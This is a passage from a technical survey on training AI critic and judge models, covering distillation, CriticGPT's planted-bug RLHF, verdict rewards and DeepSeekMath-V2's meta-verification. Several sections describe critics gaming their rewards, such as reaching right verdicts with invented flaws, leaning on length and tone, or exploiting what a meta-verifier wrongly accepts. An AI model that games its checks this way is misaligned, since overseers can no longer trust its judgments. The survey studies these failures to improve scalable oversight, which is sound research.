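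The teacher, Gemini-3.1-Pro, wrote eight critiques of each proposal. For 44.4% of proposals, at least one critique predicted the true outcome, and the researchers kept one that did. For the others, they told the teacher that its most frequent prediction was wrong and sampled eight more critiques, which produced a correct prediction for another 31.6%. For the remaining 23.9%, they revealed the outcome and asked for reasoning that led to it.

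This filter is weak, and nothing in the procedure tests whether a critique's reasons are true. A teacher guessing at random among the five outcomes would be right at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time, or 90% of the time if it could rule out one wrong outcome. Some of the surviving critiques are therefore probably lucky guesses, and those written after the outcome was revealed only explain an answer the teacher had already been given.

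Even so, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student went from 41.3% to 55.6% accuracy at predicting a gain, a tie or a loss, while Gemini scored 46.6%. This comparison is unfair to Gemini, because about two thirds of the test cases come from the groups in which it had failed eight times in a row. A better test had the critics choose which of 16 ideas to try in each round of a search. After further reinforcement learning, the student brought the average score on 29 tasks to 41.5, compared with 39.9 when Gemini chose and 38.8 without any critic. The student does seem to have learned something from the real outcomes that it didn't get from Gemini, but its advantage is much smaller than the benchmark suggests.

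Zheng and colleagues also gave their teacher reference solutions to competition problems. They then had GPT-4-Turbo delete phrases such as "According to the reference" from the critiques, because the student would have no reference to consult. The edited critiques still draw on the solutions, so the student learns to point out errors as confidently as if it had seen the solution, much as a critic trained on review comments learns to name problems it can't see. Xie and colleagues similarly used test results to synthesize CTRL's first critiques.

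### Learning from one's own critiques

A developer whose model is already among the strongest has no stronger model to copy. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2025) gives this as one reason to let a model learn from itself. Yu, Chen and colleagues wanted a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score, and they had pairs of responses in which one was known to be preferred. The model wrote several critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair if the preferred response had the higher average score.

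Because this filter works on averages, a poor critique can pass if the others are good enough. The same model therefore either summarized what the critiques had in common or rated them so that only the best were kept. Training began with the critiques alone and shifted toward predicting scores in the final pass through the data. The resulting reward model was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than ordinary reward models and judges.

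In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models that reason at length before they answer. The model solves a math problem and then critiques its solution, and they keep the critique if it ends with the right answer. They then train the model on the critiques they kept, which they call self-critique fine-tuning. It uses the same loss as distillation, with the model as its own teacher. The best mix had two critiques that corrected a wrong solution for every critique that confirmed a right one, and 1,500 examples in total were enough.

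As a test, each critic corrected another model's solutions to the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. Seven of the solutions were right before correction, and the researchers counted the right answers again afterwards.

| Critic | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Trained on its own critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Trained on critiques by DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

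The stronger teacher did better, but only by two problems, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion. The critic also supplied the new answers, so the test partly measures how well it solves problems. Smaller models gained almost nothing from their own critiques. Across four benchmarks, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 42.0% to 42.5%, perhaps because a weak model writes few critiques worth learning from.

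### What the student copies besides the critiques

Filtering can remove false criticisms, but it can't add criticisms of flaws the teacher missed, so a student can learn to miss the same flaws, as it can when it learns from human labelers. The problem is more direct when a model learns from its own critiques, because there is no separate teacher to catch what it misses.

Students also copy the teacher's style, which can hurt their performance. Wang, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on an existing set of critiques that were much shorter than its usual reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 competition fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the drop to the short format. This seems plausible, because training on critiques in the model's own long format raised its accuracy to 60.2%.

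The answers being critiqued in the training data matter as much as the critiques. The Feedback Collection has answers at five levels of quality, but GPT-4 wrote them from a reference answer, and Lan and colleagues object that they all resemble the reference far more than real answers would. Their own student model did best when it trained on a mix of low-, medium- and high-quality answers.

*Critic-CoT* had a more serious imbalance. Its first dataset for competition problems contained 69,775 critiques of wrong solutions and only 1,606 of right ones. A model trained on it found 94% of wrong solutions, but over a third of the solutions it flagged were right. When it revised its own work using these critiques, its accuracy fell from 53.2% to 41.2%. It had learned to inspect solutions step by step, but it had also learned a bias toward reporting errors. Zheng and colleagues then added critiques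 of the student's own solutions, in a nearly even mix of right and wrong, and used the teacher only where the student failed. After training on both sets, revision raised accuracy only slightly, from 57.6% to 57.8%.

The written reasoning still helps. When Zheng and colleagues trained the model to give only a label for each step, the accuracy of its verdicts on competition problems fell from 72.2% to 63.8%.

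### When distillation is enough

The gain from reinforcement learning after distillation depends on what the builder can check. The table compares student models before and after each stage. Yang and colleagues score a critic by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on wrong solutions, where it must find the first wrong step, and its accuracy on correct ones.

| Student and measure | Before | After SFT | Teacher | After reinforcement learning |
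|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 7B, finding the first error | 34.1 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 63.5 to 67.1 |
| Bai and colleagues, 9B, accuracy of verdicts | 41.3 | 55.6 | 46.6 | 60.7 |
| Bai and colleagues, 35B, accuracy of verdicts | 36.4 | 60.3 | 46.6 | 63.3 |
| Lan and colleagues, 7B, F1 of verdicts | 24.7 | 75.2 | 78.8 (GPT-4) | 75.7 |

Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 4,500 critiques, and it matched a teacher model ten times its size. After reinforcement learning, it performed well above the teacher, because the reward was based on known errors and no longer depended on which errors the teacher could detect. Lan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning but had no known errors to base the reward on. Their model's verdicts barely improved, although its written critiques were rated somewhat higher.

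Distillation is therefore often enough if the goal is a cheaper version of a critic that already works, or if the task has no answer key and the teacher's judgment is the best signal available. More data may not help much. Lan and colleagues found that their gains leveled off after about 12,000 examples. If verdicts can be checked, or the critic has to outperform every available teacher, distillation is better seen as a first step.

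The form of the copied critiques matters, though sometimes the effect is clear only after reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues trained one critic on free-form critiques and another on critiques that had to compare the old and new programs on every item of a fixed list of criteria. After SFT, their accuracy was similar, at 54.6% and 55.6%. Under reinforcement learning, the free-form critic's analyses became shorter and more superficial and its accuracy fell to 40.3%, while the accuracy of the critic with the fixed list rose to 60.7%.

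## Reinforcement learning on human ratings of critiques

People can often recognize a better critique than they would have written, so a critic can learn things from their ratings that it could not learn from their own critiques. The best-known critic trained this way is CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI from a model in the GPT-4 family. They followed the usual steps of RLHF, but first had contractors insert bugs into the code that would be critiqued.

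### Planting the bugs

The code came from the questions and answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues kept answers that were at least half Python and extracted the largest block of code from each. A contractor then added a subtle bug to the code and described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. In the paper's illustration, the contractor adds the shared-list bug to a correct version of `n_lists`.

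The contractors had access to an existing critic and had to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic caught the bug all three times, they were supposed to make it harder to find. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. The researchers replaced the critic twice during the months of collection, so contractors tested their bugs against ChatGPT at some points and an early CriticGPT at others.

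The rule is fairly lenient, since a bug that the critic finds 80% of the time still passes with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. This leniency is probably an advantage, because raters learn little from comparing critiques that all find the bug or all miss it.

A critic might learn to spot signs of editing instead of bugs. To check for this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untouched code. Small models struggled and larger ones did steadily better, so the edits left at least no obvious signs.

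### Rating the critiques

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor answered each question on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the planted bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
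| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Problems missing | All mentioned |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | Worst | Best |

Contractors also had to explain their ratings, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of tasks (a median of 14% of each contractor's work). Contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than an independent rater did. Their critiques averaged 126 tokens and the models' averaged 310, so this bias may have taught the critic to be brief as well as accurate.

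The dataset also included critiques of unmodified code. McAleese and colleagues say tampered code made up the large majority of their data, but their token counts imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones.

### The reward model and PPO

Only the overall ranking trains the reward model. A ranking of four critiques gives it up to six pairs to learn from. The other questions affect the reward only through the contractor's overall judgment. In making that judgment, contractors were instructed to favor critiques that are accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks.

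The researchers trained the reward model on all the critique comparisons and as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as their computing budget allowed. They then used PPO to train the critic on requests for critiques of answers in the same dataset. The published pipeline includes no supervised fine-tuning on critiques, probably because a model of this size already writes usable ones when prompted. For most results, the researchers also used the reward model at inference to search for longer critiques, a method they call Force Sampling Beam Search.

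### Why a known bug helps

McAleese and colleagues list four problems with simply rating critiques of unmodified answers. Style influences raters, who may also be unable to check an obscure claim or may miss a serious flaw the critique omits. Many answers also have no serious flaw, so critiques of them teach the critic little about finding one.

When code contains a planted bug, the rater knows of at least one serious problem that a good critique has to mention. Raters agreed more on whether a critique caught the known bug than on whether it was complete, whether it nitpicked or whether it invented a problem. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was a poorly rated ChatGPT answer without a known bug, but agreed much more when the code had a planted bug.

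Disagreement among raters shrinks the difference in reward between two critiques. A reward model that fits its data well gives them a score difference of ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of raters who prefer the first. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a polished critique to a clumsy one with the same content, and 90% prefer a critique that catches a bug to one that misses it. Polish then adds 0.85 points to the score, and catching the bug adds 2.20. But if the raters don't know about the bug and only 60% prefer the critique that catches it, catching it adds just 0.41. PPO would then raise the reward more by making the critic's writing more polished than by making it find more bugs.

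The researchers also trained critics only on comparisons for unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, and the researchers suspect that low agreement between raters produced a worse reward model. However, GPT-4 scored this experiment without human evaluation. Removing the tampered code may also have left less training data, which could account for some of the drop.

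### Results on planted and natural bugs

The main evaluation used two sets of buggy code. One contained planted bugs held out from training, and the other contained natural errors in ChatGPT's answers that earlier raters had noticed and described. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| CriticGPT compared with | Code | Share preferring CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|
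| Contractors | Natural errors | 62.8% |
| ChatGPT, prompted for a critique | Natural errors | 62.7% |
| Contractors | Planted bugs | Over 80% |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports a 63% preference rate over ChatGPT's critiques, while the paper's abstract reports 63% over human critiques. Both figures are correct. The paper gives a range of 60.5% to 65.1% for the human comparison, but this is a 69% confidence interval. A conventional 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%, still clearly above half.

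The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up, but they still made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the library the code used. Prompted ChatGPT also caught many more planted bugs than they did, so much of CriticGPT's lead over people came from the underlying model rather than from its training as a critic.

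To measure what the training added, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of many sizes, the smallest with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At each size, the trained critic missed fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers extrapolated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on planted bugs, but they call this extrapolation naive, and it doesn't cover natural errors. To compare the models on natural errors, they trained a version of ChatGPT with a budget closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version, even without the search.

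Another experiment used ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. CriticGPT wrote critiques of a large part of it, and people reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem. For 24% of those answers, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

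The difference overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged. If it had flagged half of all the answers, the problems it found would affect 12% of the whole set. Some reviewers may also have believed flaws that the critic invented, which OpenAI acknowledges its trainers sometimes do. Still, the result suggests that training on bugs in Python carried over to other kinds of work.

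### Objections to the method

Planted bugs differ from natural errors, the mistakes that models make by themselves. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and without the search it could be less comprehensive on natural errors than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest training models to insert bugs that are more natural. CriticGPT's critiques were still preferred on natural errors, even though these had the opposite bias, in favor of people, because a person had already caught every one.

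The code was also short, averaging about 400 tokens per tampered answer, and the critic saw no other files. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a later OpenAI report by Trębacz and colleagues, says that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". When they gave a newer model access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. Programmers who use it also provide a kind of rating when they act on its comments, and they change their code in response to 52.7% of them.

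Raters may still favor critiques for their style. Using code with a known bug reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the reward model learns to predict the raters' overall ranking, not whether each critique caught the bug. Developers could reward catching the bug directly, but a critic could then list every conceivable problem in the hope of including the right one.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better critiques lead to a better final model, which is the most important gap in their study. They wanted to help people rate ChatGPT's answers, and they assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data. To test this, they would have had to collect data and train a model separately with and without the critic, which they considered too expensive. They also warn that a critic could add its own consistent biases to the ratings.

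One smaller experiment came closer to a direct test. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find a convincing wrong one, but only one critique of each solution. They also used an early critic without the search, so a current one might do better.

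### Planting bugs without contractors

Human effort also limits how much data this method can produce, an objection Xie and colleagues raise against CriticGPT. Ordinary software can plant simple bugs with almost no human effort. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a program to make single changes to correct solutions to short Python problems, for example by swapping a comparison or shifting an index by one. The program kept a changed copy only if it failed at least one test, which left 7,358 bugs. The critic either calls a function correct or gives an input on which the function should fail. Running the function on that input checks the claim, so no rater is needed. Half of the training prompts contain correct code, and the critic gets no reward for claiming a bug there.

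Language models can plant more varied bugs, but the bugs aren't always realistic. For *BuggyMLE* (2026), a model planted bugs in machine learning code. Some were obvious sabotage, with made-up comments to justify them, and got the lowest realism score, 1 out of 5. A critic trained on these could do well just by looking for suspicious comments. The most realistic bugs looked like honest mistakes, such as using an unsuitable activation function throughout a network.

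Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained an error-planting model and a critic against each other on steps of math solutions. They first fine-tuned the error-planting model, called the "sneaky generator", to turn a correct step into a wrong one. To confirm that the new step was harmful, they had another model try several times to finish the solution from each version. They kept the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeeded and none from the altered step did. The critic received +1 for detecting a planted error and −1 for missing it, and the generator received the opposite. Half of the critic's training samples were ones it had judged correctly, and the samples included correct steps as well as planted errors.

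On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round. The researchers then paired it with a generator whose errors it missed only 13.2% of the time, and training on the results lowered its accuracy to 72.0%. When they instead paired that generator with the original critic, which missed 32.5% of the errors, a critic trained on data from both rounds reached 77.7%. This supports the idea behind OpenAI's one-in-three rule, that a critic learns most from errors it sometimes misses.

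Other recent work on realistic bugs trains models to repair code, but the same bugs could also be used to train critics. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) argue that deliberate bugs are unrealistic because programmers don't introduce bugs on purpose. They instead ask a coding agent to add a feature, and they keep the resulting code if it accidentally breaks existing tests. Training on 1,200 bugs, including these accidental ones, gave repair results 2% better than training on other datasets of 3,000 bugs.

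In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed 13,407 real bug fixes to get examples of how to break correct code. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on these examples to plant bugs, and kept the bugs that made a previously passing test fail. Three software engineers compared the planted bugs with real ones and judged the planted ones more likely to occur in practice 55.9% of the time. A second version first describes the bug in words, and another model then writes the code without being told that the change is harmful. For that version, the figure was 61.2%. These results suggest that the engineers found the planted bugs plausible. The written description would be useful for training critics, because it gives raters a reference for the bug, which OpenAI's contractors had to write by hand.

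Planted bugs can become unrealistic again if reinforcement learning rewards only difficulty. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to plant bugs and to fix them. It earned a reward for planting bugs that it could fix in some attempts but not all. The bugs became harder and stranger, and the model eventually got worse at fixing bugs written by people. The researchers then added a reward for resembling a set of 900 reference bugs and mixed those bugs into the repair training. The average share of bugs fixed was 7 percentage points higher than with training that didn't use the references. A critic trained against its own bug planter would probably need a similar set of reference bugs.

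### Natural bugs and human critiques as references

Known bugs can also come from past bug fixes. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, traced fixes back to the code changes that had introduced the bugs. They trained a critic to find those bugs from the original change and used a judge to decide whether each reported bug matched a known one. This avoids artificial bugs, but if the critic reports a real bug that nobody has fixed yet, it loses reward as if it were a false alarm.

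On held-out bugs from the same source, the critic started 0.09 behind Claude Opus 4.6 in F1 and caught up. On bugs that the company had collected from its own code, it narrowed the gap only from 0.49 to 0.29. So training on natural bugs doesn't guarantee that a critic will generalize either.

For open-ended work, a human critique can replace the planted bug as the reference for judging other critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled as sound or flawed. GPT-5-mini judged 24 of them correctly by itself, and 42 when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. The sample is small, but the improvement is large and resembles the effect that knowing about a bug has on human raters.

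The researchers used such comparisons to train critics to choose the better of two responses. A correct choice earns 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique's main points match those of the human critique. Because most of their data had no human critiques, they trained a second model to predict the bonus. *EnGRICH* turns human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover, and trains a model to write such lists for new examples. Its experiments also compare training a critic to imitate 12,000 human critiques with using the same critiques as references for a reward.

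| Training | Accuracy, 4B model | Accuracy, 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Copying the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for the right choice and for agreeing with those critiques | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| *EnGRICH*, with 48,000 further choices | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Accuracy is how often the critic picks the better response, averaged over seven benchmarks. Training the smaller model to copy the critiques slightly lowered its accuracy, while using the critiques as references improved both models. Some of that improvement comes from the reward for picking the better response, which the model trained to copy did not receive.

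Both projects also used their critics as reward models to train another language model. OpenAI had considered this kind of test too expensive, though these projects ran it without human raters. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the resulting model won 52% and lost 39% of its comparisons with a model trained using a critic that had been rewarded only for correct choices.

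## Rewarding verdicts that can be checked, and checking the reasons behind them

A verdict reward needs no human ratings of critiques, only work whose correctness is already known. If v is the true verdict and v̂ is the critic's verdict, then

R = 1 if v̂ = v, and R = 0 otherwise.

Critique-RL uses only this reward in its first stage. The reward gives no credit for polished style, but, like filtering critiques by their verdicts, it fails to distinguish true reasons from invented ones.

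### Where the truth comes from

Every source of ground-truth verdicts is sometimes wrong, and the critic learns those errors. For example, if a program has a bug that its tests miss, a critic that points out the bug gets a reward of 0.

| Source of the truth | Suitable work | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Programs | No test triggers the bug |
| Known final answers | Math problems | Faulty reasoning reaches the right answer |
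| Experts' scores | Proofs | Experts overlook errors, and their time is expensive |
| People's choices between two responses | Open-ended requests | People disagree or choose by style |
| A proof-checking program | Proofs that also have a formal version | The formal version fails although the mathematics is sound |

### The mix of right and wrong work

Suppose 80% of the answers in the training data are wrong. A critic that always says "wrong" earns 0.8 on average, while one that judges 75% of both right and wrong answers correctly earns only 0.75. In general, if q is the share of right answers, and P₁ and P₂ are the critic's accuracy on right and wrong answers, the expected reward is

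qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂.

When q is below one half, a gain in P₂ raises the reward more than an equal loss in P₁ lowers it, so training pushes the critic toward the verdict "wrong". Under GRPO, the critic can also get stuck giving that verdict, because a group whose rewards are all equal provides no training signal.

In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics on a model's own solutions to math problems. Only about 10% of the solutions were right early in training, so a critic could earn most of the reward by always saying "wrong". They first tried multiplying the reward by 1/(2q) for right solutions and by 1/(2(1 − q)) for wrong ones, where q is the share of solutions that are right. The expected reward is then (P₁ + P₂)/2 whatever the mix, where P₁ and P₂ are the critic's accuracy on right and wrong solutions. At q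 = 0.2 the weights are 2.5 and 0.625, and always saying "wrong" earns 0.5 on average. They also tried keeping one right and one wrong solution to each problem and dropping problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. On a balanced test, verdicts were 74.9% accurate without either remedy, 77.4% with the weights and 78.6% with the balanced data.

Developers can also make the rewards unequal on purpose. When Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.8 for correctly calling an answer wrong and 0.6 for correctly calling one right, the critic approved fewer doubtful answers. With these rewards, a critic that assigns an answer probability p of being right gets a higher expected reward by saying "wrong" when 0.8(1 − p) > 0.6p, or p is below about 57%.

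Choosing difficult examples can unbalance the data too. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues had experts annotate hard university-level proofs, most of which contained errors. Adding more of these proofs to the training data raised a critic's accuracy on invalid proofs from 72.1% to 79.8%, but lowered its accuracy on valid ones from 66.1% to 56.8%. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted. Accuracy on valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while accuracy on invalid ones fell slightly, to 77.0%.

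### Right verdicts for invented reasons

A model that makes a mistake while solving a math problem rarely gets the right final answer, but a critic that guesses between two verdicts is often right, even with balanced data. Yang and colleagues call the verdict reward noisy because it therefore reinforces many critiques whose reasoning is wrong.

Kong and colleagues measured how often existing models reach the right verdict for wrong or incomplete reasons. They asked models to judge 888 proofs and had another model compare each critique with an expert's analysis. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the expert's. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

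Training on verdicts can increase the share of correct verdicts whose reasons do not match a reference explanation. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges that explain which of two responses is better. On comparisons from HelpSteer3, the verdict reward raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of mismatched reasons among correct verdicts from 40.0% to 46.9%. This share rose in five of the six cases tested (two models on three benchmarks).

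*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that training a judge with the verdict reward alone made its reasons less substantive. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after. The researchers think this happens because careful checking adds little to the reward, so the judge relies on superficial cues such as length and tone.

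To fix this, they multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons. They split people's explanations into single points, match these one to one with the judge's list of reasons, and compute the average precision, which is higher if the matching reasons come earlier in the judge's list. If no reasons match, the score is zero, so even a correct verdict gets no reward. Suppose people gave two reasons and the judge lists three. If the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If its second and third match, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58.

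With this reward, the share of people's reasons that the judge also gave rose from 25% to 37%, whereas the verdict reward alone lowered it to 21%. On creative writing, which was outside the training data, the gain was only about one percentage point. The verdicts also improved. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 70.0% after verdict-only training. When only the reasons were rewarded, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

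*Judging the Justification* (2026) works without reference explanations. It scores a judge's reasons on their soundness, their coverage and how well they support the verdict. Even when all the sampled judgments have the right verdict, it forms training pairs by matching better reasons with worse ones.

### The reward in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same idea to proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a language model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians scored a random selection of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with fatal errors or severe gaps.

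The critic reads a proof without a reference solution, describes any flaws and predicts the score. If s is the experts' score and s′ the prediction, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by a format reward that is 0 if the response lacks a required part. Close predictions earn partial credit, so a critic that always predicts 0.5 earns at least 0.5 on every proof.

This reward has the usual weakness that a critic can predict the right score for a flawed proof and invent the flaw. So the experts also scored a set of the critic's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are false, and 0.5 if only some are. If all the reported flaws are real, or it reports none, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it contains misstatements or its predicted score doesn't fit the flaws. The researchers then trained the critic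 with the reward

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

The table shows the effect on analyses of a proof whose true score is 0.5, assuming the analyses are correctly formatted and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Analysis | Predicted score | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real, minor flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports only an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
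| Reports the real flaw and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports a real flaw that justifies the low score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports a real flaw too minor for the low score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reports no flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows that meta-verification penalizes invented flaws but not missed ones. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only R_score penalizes missed flaws.

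With meta-verification, the critic gets a higher average reward by leaving out doubtful minor flaws. Suppose a proof's only possible flaw is minor and is real with probability p. If the critic reports the flaw and predicts a score of 0.5, its reward is 1 when the flaw is real and 0 when it isn't, so p on average. If it reports nothing and predicts 1, its average reward is 1 − p/2. Reporting the flaw is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. Without meta-verification, a false report would still get a reward of 0.5, and the threshold would be one half. For a possible fatal flaw, the threshold is one half with or without meta-verification.

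On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that supplied the training reward also measured this quality, so part of the gain may come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. The measure also doesn't count missed flaws, but the critic probably didn't improve just by reporting fewer flaws, since its predicted scores would then have become less accurate.

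Kong and colleagues tested whether better reasons also lead to better verdicts. They trained one critic with a verdict reward and another with a reward from a meta-verifier that could see the experts' analyses. The meta-verifier's reward raised accuracy on invalid proofs from 67.3% to 72.1% and on valid ones from 65.5% to 66.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

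Shao and colleagues then used their critic to reward a proof generator, which also learned to assess its own proofs. With a large amount of computation per problem, the generator solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Labeling new proofs automatically

As a generator improves, its errors become subtler, and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labeling:

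1. The critic writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports flaws m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

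The procedure assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The critic has to examine every step and notice that something is missing or false, while the meta-verifier only has to look at the place named and decide whether the objection holds. Shao and colleagues add that language models need fewer examples to learn to check flaws than to find them.

Suppose the critic finds a subtle flaw in 20% of its analyses. It will then find the flaw in at least two of 16 analyses 86% of the time. If a single check wrongly confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time, a majority of five checks will do so only 6% of the time. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. If the critic can't recognize a certain kind of error, it will miss it in all 16 analyses, and the proof will be labeled as perfect. Training on that label then teaches the critic to approve such proofs.

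In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. The researchers say the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure.

*ScalePRM* (2025) also trains critics without known answers. A model verifies a solution step by step, critiques its verification, and merges the two into a corrected verification.

### Checking the meta-verifier

A meta-verifier is a language model too, and it can confirm a flaw that doesn't exist. DeepSeek used the experts' scores of the analyses as a safeguard, but the researchers also trained the critic on those scores so that one model could both write analyses and check them. If that model has learned something false about mathematics, it may report a flaw that doesn't exist and then confirm it.

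A meta-verifier makes fewer mistakes when it is given the answer, because it then only has to compare two texts about the proof instead of understanding the whole proof. When Kong and colleagues gave theirs the experts' analyses, its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

Lai and colleagues also used reference explanations. Their judge receives a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a meta-judge finds that it gives the main reasons in the reference. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, this cut the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 46.9% under the verdict reward to 29.2%. Its verdicts were also slightly more accurate, at 76.3%.

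Lai and colleagues checked their main meta-judge, Gemini 3 Pro, against human annotators. It was too expensive to use in training, so they replaced it there with an open model whose decisions largely agreed with Gemini's (F1 between 84 and 91). But Gemini had also written the reference explanations, in most cases after seeing which response people preferred. When Gemini was tested as a judge, only 2% to 6% of its correct verdicts had mismatched reasons, the lowest share of any model. That may be partly because its reasons were compared with explanations it had written itself. A judge can also lose its reward for giving a valid reason that the reference doesn't mention, although the researchers think this rarely happens.

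Human-written references cost more but avoid this circularity. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that a weaker and a stronger model gave almost identical scores when matching reasons against such references (R² = 0.98), so the choice of meta-judge may matter less than the quality of the reference.

Developers can also ask for reasons in a form that is easier to check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains critics to judge images. The critics did substantially better when they drew a box around the flaw, with separate training objectives for the verdict and the box, than when they explained the flaw in words.

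### Step labels from a proof checker

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels proof steps using Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from what came before. A language model writes a proof in a single attempt and pairs each step in ordinary language with a formal one. Lean checks the formal steps in order. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. If a failure concerns only the formal syntax, another model call tries once to repair it. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps, without human annotation. The critic reads only the steps in ordinary language.

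Step labels make lucky guesses less likely. In a ten-step proof, the first error can be in any of ten places or nowhere, so there are eleven possible answers instead of two. The reward is 0.7 times a step score plus 0.3 for the right verdict. For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the critic labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Unless the first step is wrong, giving every step the same label makes the step score zero. If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the critic flags only step 6, it earns 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65.

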